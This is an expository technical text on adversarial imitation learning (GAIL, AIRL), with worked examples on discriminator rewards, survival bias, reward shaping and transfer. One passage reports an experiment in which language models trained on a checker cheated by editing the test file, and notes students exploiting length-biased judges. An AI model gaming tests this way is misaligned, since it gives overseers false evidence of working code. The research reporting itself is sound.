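Reacher was the exception, with cloning outperforming GAIL. With four segments, cloning scored −11.0, while the expert scored −4.1 and a random policy scored −43.2. GAIL scored −67.2, worse than random. An entropy bonus with λ = 0.001 raised GAIL's score to −32.4, still far below cloning's. With 18 segments, cloning scored −4.8 and GAIL scored between −5.0 and −8.3, depending on λ.

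On all the other tasks, Ho and Ermon set the entropy weight λ to zero. In the theorem, the entropy term makes the solution unique and links the policy to causal-entropy IRL, but most of the results were obtained without it, so they are evidence for matching occupancy measures with a discriminator.

GAIL can learn from few demonstrations, but it needs a lot of practice in the environment. HalfCheetah's four segments contain about 200 recorded steps in total, but the learner practised for 25 million steps, and for 75 million on Humanoid. Ho and Ermon say this amount of practice is comparable to what TRPO needed to train the experts from the true reward. To speed up learning, they suggested starting from a policy trained by behavioural cloning, which requires no practice.

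### Why the final discriminator is not a reward

If GAIL succeeds completely in the toll example, the policy also takes the toll road 80 per cent of the time. The best discriminator then outputs one half for both roads, so both have a reward of 0.69, and a driver who maximised this reward would have no reason to prefer either. More generally, *A Pragmatic Look at Deep Imitation Learning* (2021) notes that a discriminator trained to optimality returns 0.5 for both the learner's and the expert's state-action pairs. Its output is arbitrary in states that neither visits.

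During training, the reward does carry information, but only relative to the current policy. The best discriminator depends on the ratio $\rho_E/\rho_\pi$, so the reward is higher for choices the policy currently makes too rarely compared with the expert. If the policy overshoots and takes the toll road 90 per cent of the time, the free road earns the higher reward.

The entropy bonus would preserve some of the difference in reward between the roads. With λ = 1, the toll game settles where the policy takes the toll road 61 per cent of the time and the toll road's reward is higher by 0.43. This difference has the right sign but is well below the 1.39 that maximum entropy IRL infers, and the imitation is worse. Without the bonus, the imitation can be perfect, but the reward is flat. *C-GAIL* (2024) proves that GAIL's training does not converge to the state in which $D$ is one half and the policy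 equals the expert's. This is because the reward is flat in that state, so only the entropy bonus acts on the policy, and it pushes the policy towards randomness.

In practice, discriminators do not reach the optimum, and the reward they still provide can be misleading. *Transferable Reward Learning by Dynamics-Agnostic Discriminator Ensemble* (2022) evaluated copies of GAIL's discriminator, saved every five iterations, on behaviour of varying quality from a separate policy trained on the true reward. Early copies recognised poor behaviour well, but the copy at convergence gave it a higher reward than good behaviour, presumably because the learner had long since stopped producing poor behaviour and the discriminator no longer trained on it.

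A good final policy doesn't show that the reward was informative during training, either. The reward $-\log(1-D)$ is always positive, so an agent collects more reward just by keeping the episode going. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (2018) calls this a survival bonus and points out that a learner can often solve a task with any strictly positive reward. In tasks such as Hopper and Walker, where falling over ends the episode, part of GAIL's success may come from this bonus.

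The bonus does harm when the expert finishes quickly. Suppose the expert goes from A to B to the goal, and both moves currently earn a reward of 1. An agent that shuttles between A and B earns 1 for each move to B and close to 0 for each move back. With γ = 0.9, the expert's route has a discounted return of 1.9 and shuttling has 5.3. Shuttling has the higher return whenever γ exceeds about 0.62. If the agent went from A to B too often, the discriminator would eventually lower the reward for that move, so the bias doesn't always make imitation fail. In the valley task, where every extra step loses a point, GAIL averaged about −101, against −99 for the expert.

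Chirra, Teoh and colleagues (2025), in *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning*, looked for a better way of turning the discriminator's output into a reward. They had a language model propose 200 candidate formulas and tested each by training a policy on a small version of Space Invaders. With $x=\log(\rho_E/\rho_\pi)$, the winner was

$$r(x)=\tfrac12\,\sigma(x)\,\big(\tanh(x)+1\big),$$

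where σ is the sigmoid function. For $x=-2$, a level typical of near-random behaviour, GAIL's reward is still 18 per cent of its value at $x=0$. The new formula gives less than 1 per cent. On the game used for the search, it raised the return by 12.5 per cent over GAIL, and it also did better on average on control tasks and games outside the search. The advantage depends on the rest of the set-up, however. Across five ways of regularising the discriminator, the new formula won with three and GAIL with two. It also corresponds to no valid divergence, so it lacks GAIL's theoretical backing.

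### Imitating text

Language models are natural candidates for this method because good text is plentiful and a reward for it is hard to write down. The prompt is the state, and the whole answer is the action. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025) describes an early attempt, TextGAIL, which trained a GPT-2-style model against a discriminator.

Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, used adversarial imitation to train small student models on the answers of GPT-5-Chat, a commercial model that provides text but not its probabilities. They collected the teacher's answers to 200,000 prompts. The discriminator is a copy of the student with an extra output that scores an answer, and it learns to score the teacher's answer above the student's answer to the same prompt. The student then learns, by reinforcement learning, to produce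 answers that the discriminator scores higher. They compared this method with ordinary fine-tuning on the teacher's answers, which is behavioural cloning. GPT-4o graded the results on 500 unseen prompts, and the teacher scored 51.7.

| Student | Before training | Fine-tuning | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 45.8 | 47.5 | 48.9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 48.7 | 49.2 | 50.8 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 50.0 | 50.6 | 52.1 |
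| Llama 3.2 3B | 44.0 | 47.6 | 48.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 46.9 | 49.7 | 50.3 |

Adversarial training also beat fine-tuning on three other sets of prompts, where fine-tuning sometimes made the Qwen students worse. In nearly all comparisons, human judges preferred the adversarially trained students' answers more than half the time. But the largest student's answers averaged 439 tokens after adversarial training, against 319 after fine-tuning and 329 for the teacher. A perfect imitator would match the teacher's length, and a model acting as judge may favour longer answers.

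In the most instructive test, Ye and colleagues trained a discriminator on the answers of a fine-tuned student, then froze it and used it as the reward. After about 300 steps, the student was writing answers of up to 1,300 tokens that scored well but did not resemble the teacher's at all. When the discriminator kept learning, training stayed stable for thousands of steps. Both results would be expected if a discriminator is informative only about the policy it trained against.

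Even so, this task may not need continual retraining. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SODA*, sampled the untrained student's answers once and paired each with the teacher's. After a brief round of fine-tuning, they applied direct preference optimisation, which makes preferred answers more probable relative to rejected ones without a separate reward model. The method matched or beat adversarial training in 15 of 16 combinations of student and test set, ran ten times faster and used 27 per cent less peak memory. It relies on the student's original answers being almost always worse than the teacher's. That is reasonable when a small model copies a much larger one, but those original answers should become less useful for training as the student improves.

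Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025), in *Escaping the Verifier*, set out to train models to reason using only expert answers, with no program to check the results. They ran into the problem of the flat discriminator. As the policy approaches the expert, a critic given one answer at a time ends up guessing, which makes the reward noisy. Their critic instead compares the expert's answer with the policy's. It writes out its reasoning, then either labels one answer as the expert's or declares a tie. The same language model serves as both critic and policy.

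On puzzles in which four numbers must be combined to make 24, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with this method solved 54.4 per cent, compared with 40.7 per cent after fine-tuning on the expert's answers and 57.7 per cent after training with a checker. On general mathematics problems, a 7-billion-parameter model reached 57.5 per cent, compared with 49.3 per cent for the best alternative without a checker and 66.2 per cent after training with one. The method therefore recovers much of the benefit of a checker, though not all of it on harder problems.

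The 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy on the mathematics problems fell from 41.3 to 36.9 per cent when the critic judged one answer at a time instead of comparing answers. It fell to 35.4 per cent when the critic trained only on recent answers, because the policy could return to earlier exploits that the critic no longer detected. After training, using the critic to choose among 16 answers by knockout raised the larger model's accuracy from 57.8 to 68.4 per cent. So a critic that compares answers can retain information that GAIL's discriminator loses at convergence.

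When a checker exists, a discriminator can reward qualities the checker misses. *Right in the Right Way* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2026) multiplies their scores, so the reward is $D$, the estimated probability that an answer came from the demonstrations, if the answer passes the check, and zero if it fails. In bug fixing, this raised accuracy from 50 to 65 per cent with edits about as small as those of human programmers. Training on the check alone led the model to rewrite whole programs.

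Damani and colleagues also tested a checker that the model could cheat by editing the file containing the tests. After fine-tuning, training on the checker alone produced cheating rates above 96 per cent. With the discriminator, the rate was 1 per cent and true accuracy rose from 20 to 60 per cent. About 10 per cent of the demonstrations contained the same cheat, so the model cheated less than the examples it was imitating. Cheating rose briefly early in training, then fell. The researchers suggest that once cheating became common, the discriminator could use it to recognise the model's answers. They don't expect the method to prevent every such exploit, and it depends on demonstrations that mostly show the intended behaviour.

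In their story-writing experiment, a discriminator that read the full stories relied heavily on length, and the length of the model's stories swung widely during training. Damani and colleagues therefore gave the discriminator short summaries of plot, style and tone instead. Training became steadier, and the win rate against human stories, as judged by another language model, rose from 2 to 22 per cent. But choosing what goes into the summaries means deciding which features of the expert's behaviour to match, a decision that GAIL's unrestricted discriminator had seemed to remove.

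## Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning

By the end of 2016, two adversarial algorithms had opposite weaknesses. Finn, Christiano and colleagues' discriminator contains a reward, but it classifies whole trajectories. GAIL's discriminator classifies single state-action pairs and trains well, but it no longer contains a reward once the imitation succeeds. In *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Fu, Luo and Levine (2017) put a reward inside a discriminator that works on single steps. They called the method adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL).

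### From whole trajectories to single steps

Fu and colleagues also built the trajectory-level discriminator, and it learned very poorly. They blame overfitting and high variance in its estimates. Fifty demonstrations of 1,000 steps each contain 50,000 state-action pairs but only 50 trajectories, each described by thousands of numbers, so a network can easily memorise the trajectories. The discriminator also gives each trajectory a single score, which doesn't identify which of the policy's 1,000 actions were unlike the expert's.

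AIRL's discriminator is

$$D(s,a)=\frac{e^{f(s,a)}}{e^{f(s,a)}+\pi(a\mid s)},$$

where $f$ is a trainable function and $\pi(a\mid s)$ is the probability that the current policy gives to the action. The program can compute π, so only $f$ has to be learned. There is no separate constant for the partition function, because $f$ can absorb it.

Suppose again that drivers take the toll road 80 per cent of the time and the policy takes it 50 per cent of the time. The best $f$ is ln 0.8 for the toll road and ln 0.2 for the free road, which gives 0.62 and 0.29, the same outputs as GAIL's best discriminator. Once the policy matches the drivers, both discriminators output one half for each road, but AIRL's $f$ is still −0.22 for the toll road and −1.61 for the free road. The gap of 1.39 is the toll weight that maximum entropy IRL infers.

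Training alternates between the discriminator and the policy as in GAIL, except that the discriminator's updates change $f$ and the policy's reward is $\log D-\log(1-D)$. Fu and colleagues also kept samples from the previous 20 rounds as negative examples, to make the final reward easier to optimise from scratch.

### What the discriminator's gradient estimates

Fu and colleagues wanted to show that training this classifier amounts to fitting a reward by maximum likelihood. Without discounting, the gradient of the log-likelihood is

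$$\sum_t\Big(\mathbb{E}_E[\nabla f(s_t,a_t)]-\mathbb{E}_{p_t}[\nabla f(s_t,a_t)]\Big),$$

where $p_t(s,a)$ is the probability, under the model with reward $f$, of being in state $s$ and taking action $a$ at time $t$. As in every maximum entropy method, it is the expert's average minus the model's.

For the classifier, $\log D=f-\log(e^f+\pi)$ and $\log(1-D)=\log\pi-\log(e^f+\pi)$. Lowering the classification loss therefore follows the gradient

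$$\sum_t\left(\mathbb{E}_E[\nabla f]-\mathbb{E}_{\mu_t}\!\left[\frac{e^{f}}{\frac12e^{f}+\frac12\pi}\,\nabla f\right]\right),$$

where $\mu_t$ is the even mixture of the expert's and the policy's state-action pairs at time $t$. Now multiply the top and bottom of the fraction by $\pi_t(s)$, the probability that the policy is in state $s$ at time $t$. The numerator becomes

$$\hat p_t(s,a)=\pi_t(s)\,e^{f(s,a)},$$

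and the denominator becomes an even mixture of $\hat p_t$ and the policy's own distribution. The fraction is then an importance weight, and the second term estimates an average under $\hat p_t$. This has the same form as the likelihood gradient, with $\hat p_t$ in place of $p_t$.

The two gradients match only when $\hat p_t$ equals $p_t$, which Fu and colleagues say happens once the policy is optimal for the current $f$. Until then, the states in $\hat p_t$ come from a policy that is not optimal for $f$. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) gives both this condition and a second one, that the actual mixture of expert and policy data must match the mixture the formula assumes.

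An optimal policy does not guarantee either condition. If $f$ is 0 for both roads, a driver who also values randomness does best to toss a coin. But $e^f$ is then 1 for each road, and the two values add up to 2, so they can't be probabilities. The classifier's gradient for the toll road's score is −0.07, while the likelihood gradient is 0.3. Lowering both scores to ln 0.5 leaves the best policy unchanged, but the classifier's gradient becomes 0.15, which has the same sign as the likelihood gradient and half its size, as in guided cost learning. The derivation is therefore a good argument that AIRL behaves like maximum likelihood near the solution, but a weaker argument that it does so on the way there.

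Kang also points out that AIRL's discriminator is not the trajectory-level one reduced to a single step. The true odds that a pair came from the expert depend on how often each agent reaches the state, as well as on what it does there. While the policy still differs from the expert, the best $f$ is

$$f(s,a)=\log\pi_E(a\mid s)+\log\frac{d_E(s)}{d_\pi(s)},$$

where $d_E(s)$ and $d_\pi(s)$ are the frequencies with which the expert and the policy visit the state. If the expert visits a state twice as often as the policy does, every action there earns an extra 0.69. This bonus draws the policy towards the expert's states and disappears when the frequencies match.

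The policy's side of the derivation needs no such conditions. The definition of $D$ gives

$$\log D-\log(1-D)=f(s,a)-\log\pi(a\mid s),$$

so the policy maximises reward plus entropy, as in guided cost learning, with $f$ as the reward.

### The optimum is the advantage

At the optimum, the policy equals the expert's policy $\pi_E$ and the discriminator outputs one half for every pair. Setting $D$ to one half gives $e^f=\pi_E$, so

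$$f(s,a)=\log\pi_E(a\mid s)=Q(s,a)-V(s).$$

The second equality is the soft Bellman result for a maximum causal entropy expert. The difference $Q-V$, called the advantage, measures how good an action is relative to the value of the state. The full result assumes that training reaches the optimum and that $f$ is flexible enough to represent the advantage, and it holds only at states the expert visits.

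Fu and colleagues wrote the likelihood with the 2008 path formula, which is correct only when actions have deterministic outcomes. Even when outcomes are random, the expert's policy is optimal if $f=\log\pi_E$, because the dynamics cancel and the policy's objective becomes the negative KL divergence of its trajectory distribution from the expert's.

Kang objects that the advantage is not new information, because it is the log of the expert's action probabilities, which economists already estimate directly from choices and behavioural cloning estimates too. The objection is fair if AIRL is meant to find out what the expert wants. An advantage of −0.22 for the toll road reflects how often drivers choose it, but not whether they like the road itself or where it leads. Fu and colleagues call such a reward heavily entangled, because its value for each action depends on what the best policy would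 do in the training environment. For rewards meant to transfer, they used a version in which $f$ is a shaping term plus a reward that depends only on the state.

### The imitation benchmark

Fu and colleagues compared AIRL with GAIL and the trajectory-level method on four simulated control tasks. Each learner received 50 demonstrations from an expert trained with TRPO on the true reward, and all methods used the same number of samples from the environment. In AIRL's main version, the reward could depend on both state and action. The table gives the mean true return over five runs.

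| Method | Pendulum | Ant | Swimmer | Half-Cheetah |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectory-level discriminator | −261.5 | 460.6 | −10.6 | −670.7 |
| GAIL | −226.0 | 1,358.7 | 140.2 | 1,642.8 |
| AIRL | −204.7 | 1,238.6 | 139.1 | 1,839.8 |
| AIRL, state-only reward | −221.5 | 1,089.3 | 136.4 | 891.9 |
| Expert | −179.6 | 1,537.9 | 141.1 | 1,811.2 |

AIRL and GAIL perform similarly, with AIRL ahead on Pendulum and Half-Cheetah and GAIL ahead on Ant and, barely, on Swimmer. The paper reports only means, so we can't tell whether these gaps exceed the variation between runs. Fu and colleagues conclude that learning a reward need not make imitation less efficient, contrary to a common belief at the time. The table supports this for tasks with plenty of demonstrations, but provides no evidence about very small datasets, for which GAIL was known.

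The trajectory-level method did reasonably well only on Pendulum, the simplest task. On a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the expert 100, the method scored 83 on Pendulum, 35 on Ant and 1 on Swimmer. AIRL scored 95, 82 and 99 on the same tasks. Restricting AIRL's reward to states made little difference on Pendulum and Swimmer but halved the return on Half-Cheetah.

### Rewards that prolong or end an episode

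GAIL usually trains the policy on $-\log(1-D)$ and AIRL on $\log D-\log(1-D)$. Some implementations use $\log D$. All three increase with $D$, but they differ in sign:

| $D$ | $-\log(1-D)$ | $\log D$ | $\log D-\log(1-D)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.11 | −2.30 | −2.20 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | −0.69 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 2.30 | −0.11 | 2.20 |

The sign of the reward matters when an episode can end early, for instance when a walking robot falls over. Most implementations give no reward after the end, so ending the episode is in effect worth zero. GAIL's positive rewards therefore act as a survival bonus. If every reward is negative, the agent does best to end the episode quickly, whatever the expert did.

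AIRL's reward can take either sign, but it can still favour short episodes. Early in training, the discriminator easily distinguishes the learner's behaviour from the expert's, so most rewards are negative. If $D=0.1$ at every step, the total reward is about −22 for falling over after 10 steps and about −220 for staying upright for 100. The learner may therefore learn to fall early before it learns to walk.

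Ilya Kostrikov and colleagues measured the strength of the survival bonus in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*. They fixed the output of GAIL's discriminator at 0.5 for every state-action pair, so it carried no information about the expert, and trained a policy on Hopper, a one-legged robot. The policy reached a return of about 1,000, roughly a third of the expert's, and outperformed behavioural cloning.

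The same reward failed when speed mattered. In two simulated tasks, a robot arm had to reach a block as quickly as possible or push one block next to another. People supplied 600 demonstrations in virtual reality, but an agent trained on $-\log(1-D)$ did not learn the expert's behaviour at all.

Kostrikov and colleagues' remedy is to learn a reward for having finished. They add an absorbing state, which the agent enters when an episode ends and never leaves, to both the expert's data and the learner's. The discriminator scores this state like any other. If the expert finishes sooner than the learner, the discriminator classifies the absorbing state as expert-like and gives it a high reward. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 0.1 per step in the absorbing state is worth 9.9 when the episode ends, which can easily outweigh a small bonus for each extra step. With this change, their method learned the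 arm tasks quickly.

Kostrikov and colleagues also cut the amount of interaction with the environment by a factor of about ten on average. TRPO is on-policy, so it discards its data after each policy update. They used an off-policy algorithm, which stores past transitions and trains on them repeatedly. Their discriminator therefore compares the expert with a mixture of all past policies instead of the current one. Correcting for this would require importance weights that are hard to estimate, but the method worked well without them.

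### Half a million trained agents

By 2021 there were dozens of variants, and papers seldom compared them under equal conditions. In *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?*, Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021) trained over 500,000 agents, randomly varying more than 50 design choices. They used ten tasks, five with simulated walking or running robots and five in which a robot hand turned a pen, opened a door or hammered a nail. Each agent learned from every twentieth step of 11 demonstrations. They scored each agent by its average return throughout training, which favoured fast learners. For each choice, they reported the 95th percentile of the scores, which is about the best score one could expect from trying 13 random settings of everything else.

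Their results on rewards agree with the analysis of bias. Without an absorbing state, $-\log(1-D)$ performed much better than the other rewards on tasks where good behaviour makes episodes longer. Adding the absorbing state removed this advantage, and AIRL's reward then performed best on every task with computer-generated demonstrations.

On the two tasks with human demonstrations, GAIL's reward, $-\log(1-D)$, did better than AIRL's. People pause to think, and they decided when the task was done, whereas the agent's episodes always lasted 200 steps. An exact match with the human data may therefore be impossible. With an ideal discriminator, AIRL's penalty for visiting a state the expert never visits is unbounded, while GAIL's is bounded. Orsini and colleagues suspect that this makes GAIL's reward more forgiving, though they caution against generalising from two tasks. Their broader warning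 matters more because most experiments in the field, including those of Fu and colleagues, used demonstrations from trained programs.

Orsini and colleagues use "AIRL reward" to mean only the formula $\log D-\log(1-D)$, which works with any discriminator. They tested the rest of AIRL's design separately. The shaping term made little difference. Including the policy's log probability in the discriminator made results clearly worse, mainly with soft actor-critic, an off-policy algorithm. A likely reason is that the stored data come from old policies while the formula uses the current one, so $f$ has to keep correcting for the mismatch. As Orsini and colleagues acknowledge, Fu and colleagues introduced these parts to recover a transferable reward, not to speed up imitation. This creates a trade-off, because off-policy algorithms needed far less interaction with the environment than the nearly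 on-policy one in the study, but the discriminator needs the policy term to contain a reward.

Several other choices mattered more than the field had assumed, or less:

- Rescaling the observations to a standard range often affected performance more than the choice of reward or reinforcement learning algorithm, but it could help or hurt depending on the task.
- Regularising the discriminator was unnecessary on the four easiest tasks, which many earlier papers had relied on. On harder tasks, spectral normalisation, which limits how sharply a network's output can change, was best overall. Ordinary methods such as dropout came close.
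- Without a regulariser inside the network, the discriminator did best with a learning rate 100 to 300 times lower than the policy's.
- Starting from a cloned policy, as Ho and Ermon had suggested, helped very little. The policy usually deteriorated within the first few updates.

The same year, *A Pragmatic Look at Deep Imitation Learning* compared automatically tuned versions of GAIL and related algorithms and recommended considering non-adversarial methods first.

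### Stability and sample use since 2025

Newer experiments confirm the bias in AIRL's reward. Chirra and colleagues compared reward formulas on simulated robots, where episodes have a fixed length, and on small video games, where episodes can end early. AIRL's formula did slightly better than GAIL's on the robots but poorly on the games, probably because its mostly negative rewards encouraged the agent to end the game. The best regulariser also depended on the type of task. On three games, GAIL averaged 0.85 of the expert's score with no regulariser and 0.32 with spectral normalisation, although the settings came from Orsini and colleagues' study.

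Stable training curves can also be misleading. *KlaskTron-IL* (2026) tested GAIL on a tabletop game in which each player moves a peg to knock a ball into the opponent's goal. The discriminator's loss settled at about 0.68, which would usually suggest that training had gone well, but the agent stayed around the centre of the board and scored only 1.14 goals for each one it conceded, compared with 1.05 for a cloned policy. When the researchers varied only the distance between peg and ball, the discriminator's output stayed between 0.50 and 0.52. A classifier that always outputs 0.5 has a loss of 0.69, so a loss of 0.68 can mean either that the imitation is nearly perfect or that the discriminator has learned almost nothing. The researchers do not claim that this insensitivity caused the poor play or that it is a general limit of GAIL.

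Another measure of stability is how far each episode's return departs from a smoothed learning curve. By this measure, *How to Mitigate the Distribution Shift Problem in Robotics Control* (2026) reports that the returns of a newer method, RAIL, fluctuated 31 to 45 per cent less than GAIL's on three walking and running tasks, but 47 per cent more on Ant.

Later work continues the 2018 efforts to reduce the amount of practice needed. Sen and Bhatnagar (2025), in *Enabling Off-Policy Imitation Learning with Deep Actor-Critic Stabilization*, also attribute GAIL's need for so much data to on-policy training. They train on stored data instead and keep learning stable by using two networks to estimate action values. Their method matches the expert with fewer samples.

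The advantage result leads to a more surprising saving. In *Provably Efficient Policy-Reward Co-Pretraining for Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied why a cloned policy is such a poor starting point. They proved a bound on the learner's shortfall with separate terms for errors in the initial policy and the initial reward. Cloning reduces the policy error, but training then starts with a random reward, which quickly spoils the policy.

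Their solution is to take the initial reward from the clone as well. For a maximum causal entropy expert, without discounting,

$$\log\pi_E(a\mid s)=r(s,a)+\mathbb{E}_{s'}[V(s')]-V(s),$$

which is the true reward plus a shaping term. Shaping leaves the difference in value between expert and learner unchanged, so the log probabilities of a cloned policy are a reasonable first reward, and obtaining them takes no further training.

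Xu and colleagues tested this on eight simulated control tasks, with three runs per method. Their method learned at least as fast as the best earlier ones on all eight, and on four of them it reached near-expert performance with much less practice. Pretraining only the policy was about as slow as no pretraining, and it was unstable on two tasks. The theory offers weaker support than the experiments, because it covers only small, discrete problems and its bound depends on how often the clone visits a state divided by how often the expert does, taken at the state where this ratio is largest. If the clone reaches a state the expert never visits, the ratio is infinite and the bound gives no guarantee.

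Other theoretical work studies how much data adversarial imitation needs. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Benefits of Regularization*, penalise both large rewards and departures from a reference policy. They proved that the error then falls in proportion to $1/K+1/N$, where $K$ is the number of practice episodes and $N$ the number of demonstrations. Earlier bounds for similarly general problems fall with the square roots of $K$ and $N$, so reducing the error tenfold would take a hundred times the data instead of ten times. But the new bound measures error in an objective that includes both penalties, so it does not directly limit how much true reward the imitator loses.

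Adversarial imitation does not always need fewer demonstrations than cloning. *Near-Optimal Second-Order Guarantees for Model-Based Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2025) analyses an adversarial method that also learns the dynamics. To reach an error of ε, the method needs a number of demonstrations proportional to 1/ε in a deterministic environment and 1/ε² in a random one. Cloning a deterministic expert needs only 1/ε in either case. But the bound for cloning grows with the number of policies the learner must consider, while the adversarial bound grows with the number of rewards. An adversarial method can therefore still need fewer demonstrations when the expert's behaviour is complicated but the reward behind it is simple.

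## Whether a learned reward works in a changed environment

Reward transfer means using a reward learned in one environment to train a policy in another with different dynamics. It is the main reason for learning a reward rather than copying a policy. Fu and colleagues designed AIRL to learn rewards that transfer, and identified reward shaping as the main obstacle.

### Reward shaping

Shaping began as a way to speed up reinforcement learning by adding rewards that serve as hints, but careless hints can lead an agent to learn the wrong behaviour. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016), a set of lecture slides, describes a program from 1998 that was learning to ride a bicycle. It received extra reward for riding towards the goal but no penalty for riding away, so it rode in circles around the starting point. In Klassen's simplified version, the agent receives −1 for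 every step, 100 for reaching the goal, and a bonus of 3 for each step towards it. A step forward and a step back then add up to 2 − 1 = 1, so without discounting the agent does best to go back and forth for ever.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a safe way to give hints. Assign each state a number Φ(s), called its potential, and add the discounted change in potential to the reward:

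$$\hat r(s,a,s')=r(s,a,s')+\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s).$$

If the potential rises by 3 with each step towards the goal, a step back loses the 3 that a step forward gained. The total reward for the round trip is then −2, as it was without the hints.

This works in general because subtracting Φ(s) from both sides of the Bellman equation for the optimal action value $Q^*(s,a)$ and rearranging shows that $Q^*(s,a)-\Phi(s)$ satisfies the Bellman equation for the shaped reward. It is therefore the optimal action value under that reward. Φ(s) is the same for every action in a state, so their ranking doesn't change. The argument also works with soft values. Shaping lowers both $Q$ and $V$ by Φ(s), and the causal-entropy policy depends only on $Q-V$, so even a noisy expert chooses each action exactly as often as before. Demonstrations from one environment, however many, can't determine which potential,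 if any, is mixed into the reward.

Ng and colleagues also proved that any other addition to the reward may change the optimal policy, unless one assumes more about the environment. When the dynamics are fixed and known, further changes can leave the optimal policies intact, and *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) characterises all the changes that do so in a given task.

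For a causal-entropy expert the answer is simple. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, proved that for any policy π and any function $v$ of the state, exactly one reward makes π optimal and $v$ its soft value function:

$$r(s,a)=\log\pi(a\mid s)+v(s)-\gamma\sum_{s'}T(s'\mid s,a)\,v(s').$$

Counting the unknowns gives the same result. With $n$ states and $k$ actions, a reward has $nk$ entries. The action probabilities in each state sum to one, so they provide only $n(k-1)$ independent values, which leaves one free number per state. AIRL's basic version, which learns the advantage, in effect sets all of these free numbers to zero.

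### Swapping the controls

Suppose a robot stands in the middle of a corridor with two buttons. "Right" takes it to a room with a charger and "left" takes it to an empty room. It returns to the middle from either room on the next step. The true reward is 1 in the charger's room and 0 elsewhere, with γ = 0.9. The reward arrives one step after the press, so pressing "right" is worth 0.9 more than pressing "left", and a causal-entropy expert presses "right" 71 per cent of the time.

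If the charger's room has a potential of 1 and the other two states have a potential of 0, the shaped reward is 0.9 for pressing "right" in the middle and 0 for everything else. This reward predicts the same 71 per cent.

Then someone swaps the wires, so that "left" leads to the charger. Under the true reward, an agent presses "left" 71 per cent of the time and reaches the charger as often as before. Under the shaped reward, it still presses "right" 71 per cent of the time, so it reaches the charger on 29 per cent of its trips. An agent that maximises the shaped reward without an entropy bonus never reaches the charger.

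### AIRL's state-only reward

Fu and colleagues' remedy is to give shaping its own part of the discriminator. They wrote the function inside AIRL's per-step discriminator as

$$f(s,a,s')=g(s)+\gamma\,h(s')-h(s),$$

where $g$ and $h$ are both trainable. The term $h$ can absorb the shaping. Because $g$ depends only on the state, it cannot reward a button. After training, one discards $h$ and keeps $g$.

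In the corridor, the soft values are 6.53 in the middle, 6.88 in the charger's room and 5.88 in the empty room. If $h$ equals these values and $g$ is the true reward, then $f$ for pressing "right" is 0 + 0.9 × 6.88 − 6.53 = −0.34, or log 0.71, as AIRL's optimum requires.

Fu and colleagues call a learned reward disentangled with respect to a set of dynamics if, under every dynamics in the set, it leads to the same optimal policy as the true reward. The button reward is not disentangled with respect to the two wirings. A state-only reward can fail too. Every trip in the corridor alternates between the middle and a room, so the demonstrations don't reveal the middle's reward relative to the rooms'. A reward of 2 in the middle, 1 at the charger and 0 in the empty room predicts the same behaviour as the true reward. If a new control lets the robot stay where it is, a robot maximising that reward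 will stay in the middle for ever.

A condition on the training environment excludes such cases. Two states are linked if some state can lead to either of them in one step. If A is linked to B and B to C, then A is also linked to C. The condition requires every pair of states to be linked. In the corridor, the two rooms are linked because the middle can lead to either one, but the middle is linked to neither room. A "stay" button in the middle during training would have linked all three.

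Fu and colleagues proved two theorems for true rewards that depend only on the state:

- If all states are linked, any state-only reward that yields the optimal policy in the training environment is disentangled with respect to all dynamics.
- Any reward that is disentangled with respect to all dynamics must depend only on the state.

Their proof that the reward must depend only on the state uses three states, much like the corridor, and two actions whose effects are swapped. They also proved that if every action's outcome is certain and all states are linked, AIRL's optimum gives $g=r$ and $h=V$, each up to a constant. The constant is harmless when episodes have a fixed length. If an episode can end early, adding a constant creates the same survival bonus that distorts GAIL's reward.

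### A gap when outcomes are random

The sufficiency theorem doesn't mention certain outcomes, but its proof needs them. Suppose two state-only rewards, $r$ and $r'$, produce the same policy. Their soft action values can differ only by a function of the state, Φ(s), which gives

$$r'(s)-r(s)=\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[\Phi(s')\mid s,a\big]-\Phi(s)\quad\text{for every action }a.$$

The left side is the same for every action, so the expected potential of the next state must be too. When each action has one possible outcome, Φ has the same value at every state that can follow $s$. Because the states are linked, this equality extends to all of them, and the two rewards differ only by a constant. When outcomes are random, only the averages have to be equal, but Fu and colleagues still conclude in their proof that the potentials themselves are equal.

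An extreme case with two states shows the error. Every action in either state leads to each state with probability one half. The states are linked, but the choice of action doesn't affect the next state, so an expert with any state-only reward chooses at random, and the demonstrations contain no information about the reward.

The theorem can fail even when actions do matter. Suppose there are three states and two actions, and each action has the same effects in every state. Action A leads to state 1 or state 3, each with probability 1/2. Action B leads to states 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. All three states are linked. With a discount factor of 0.9 and rewards of 0, 0 and 1, A is better than B by 0.9 × (1/2 − 1/4) = 0.225. With rewards of 0, −1 and −1, the next state's expected reward is −1/2 after A and −3/4 after B, so A is better by the same amount. The expert therefore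 chooses A 56 per cent of the time under either reward. But state 3 is best under the first reward and state 1 is best under the second, so an agent that learned the wrong reward and could move freely would go to the wrong state.

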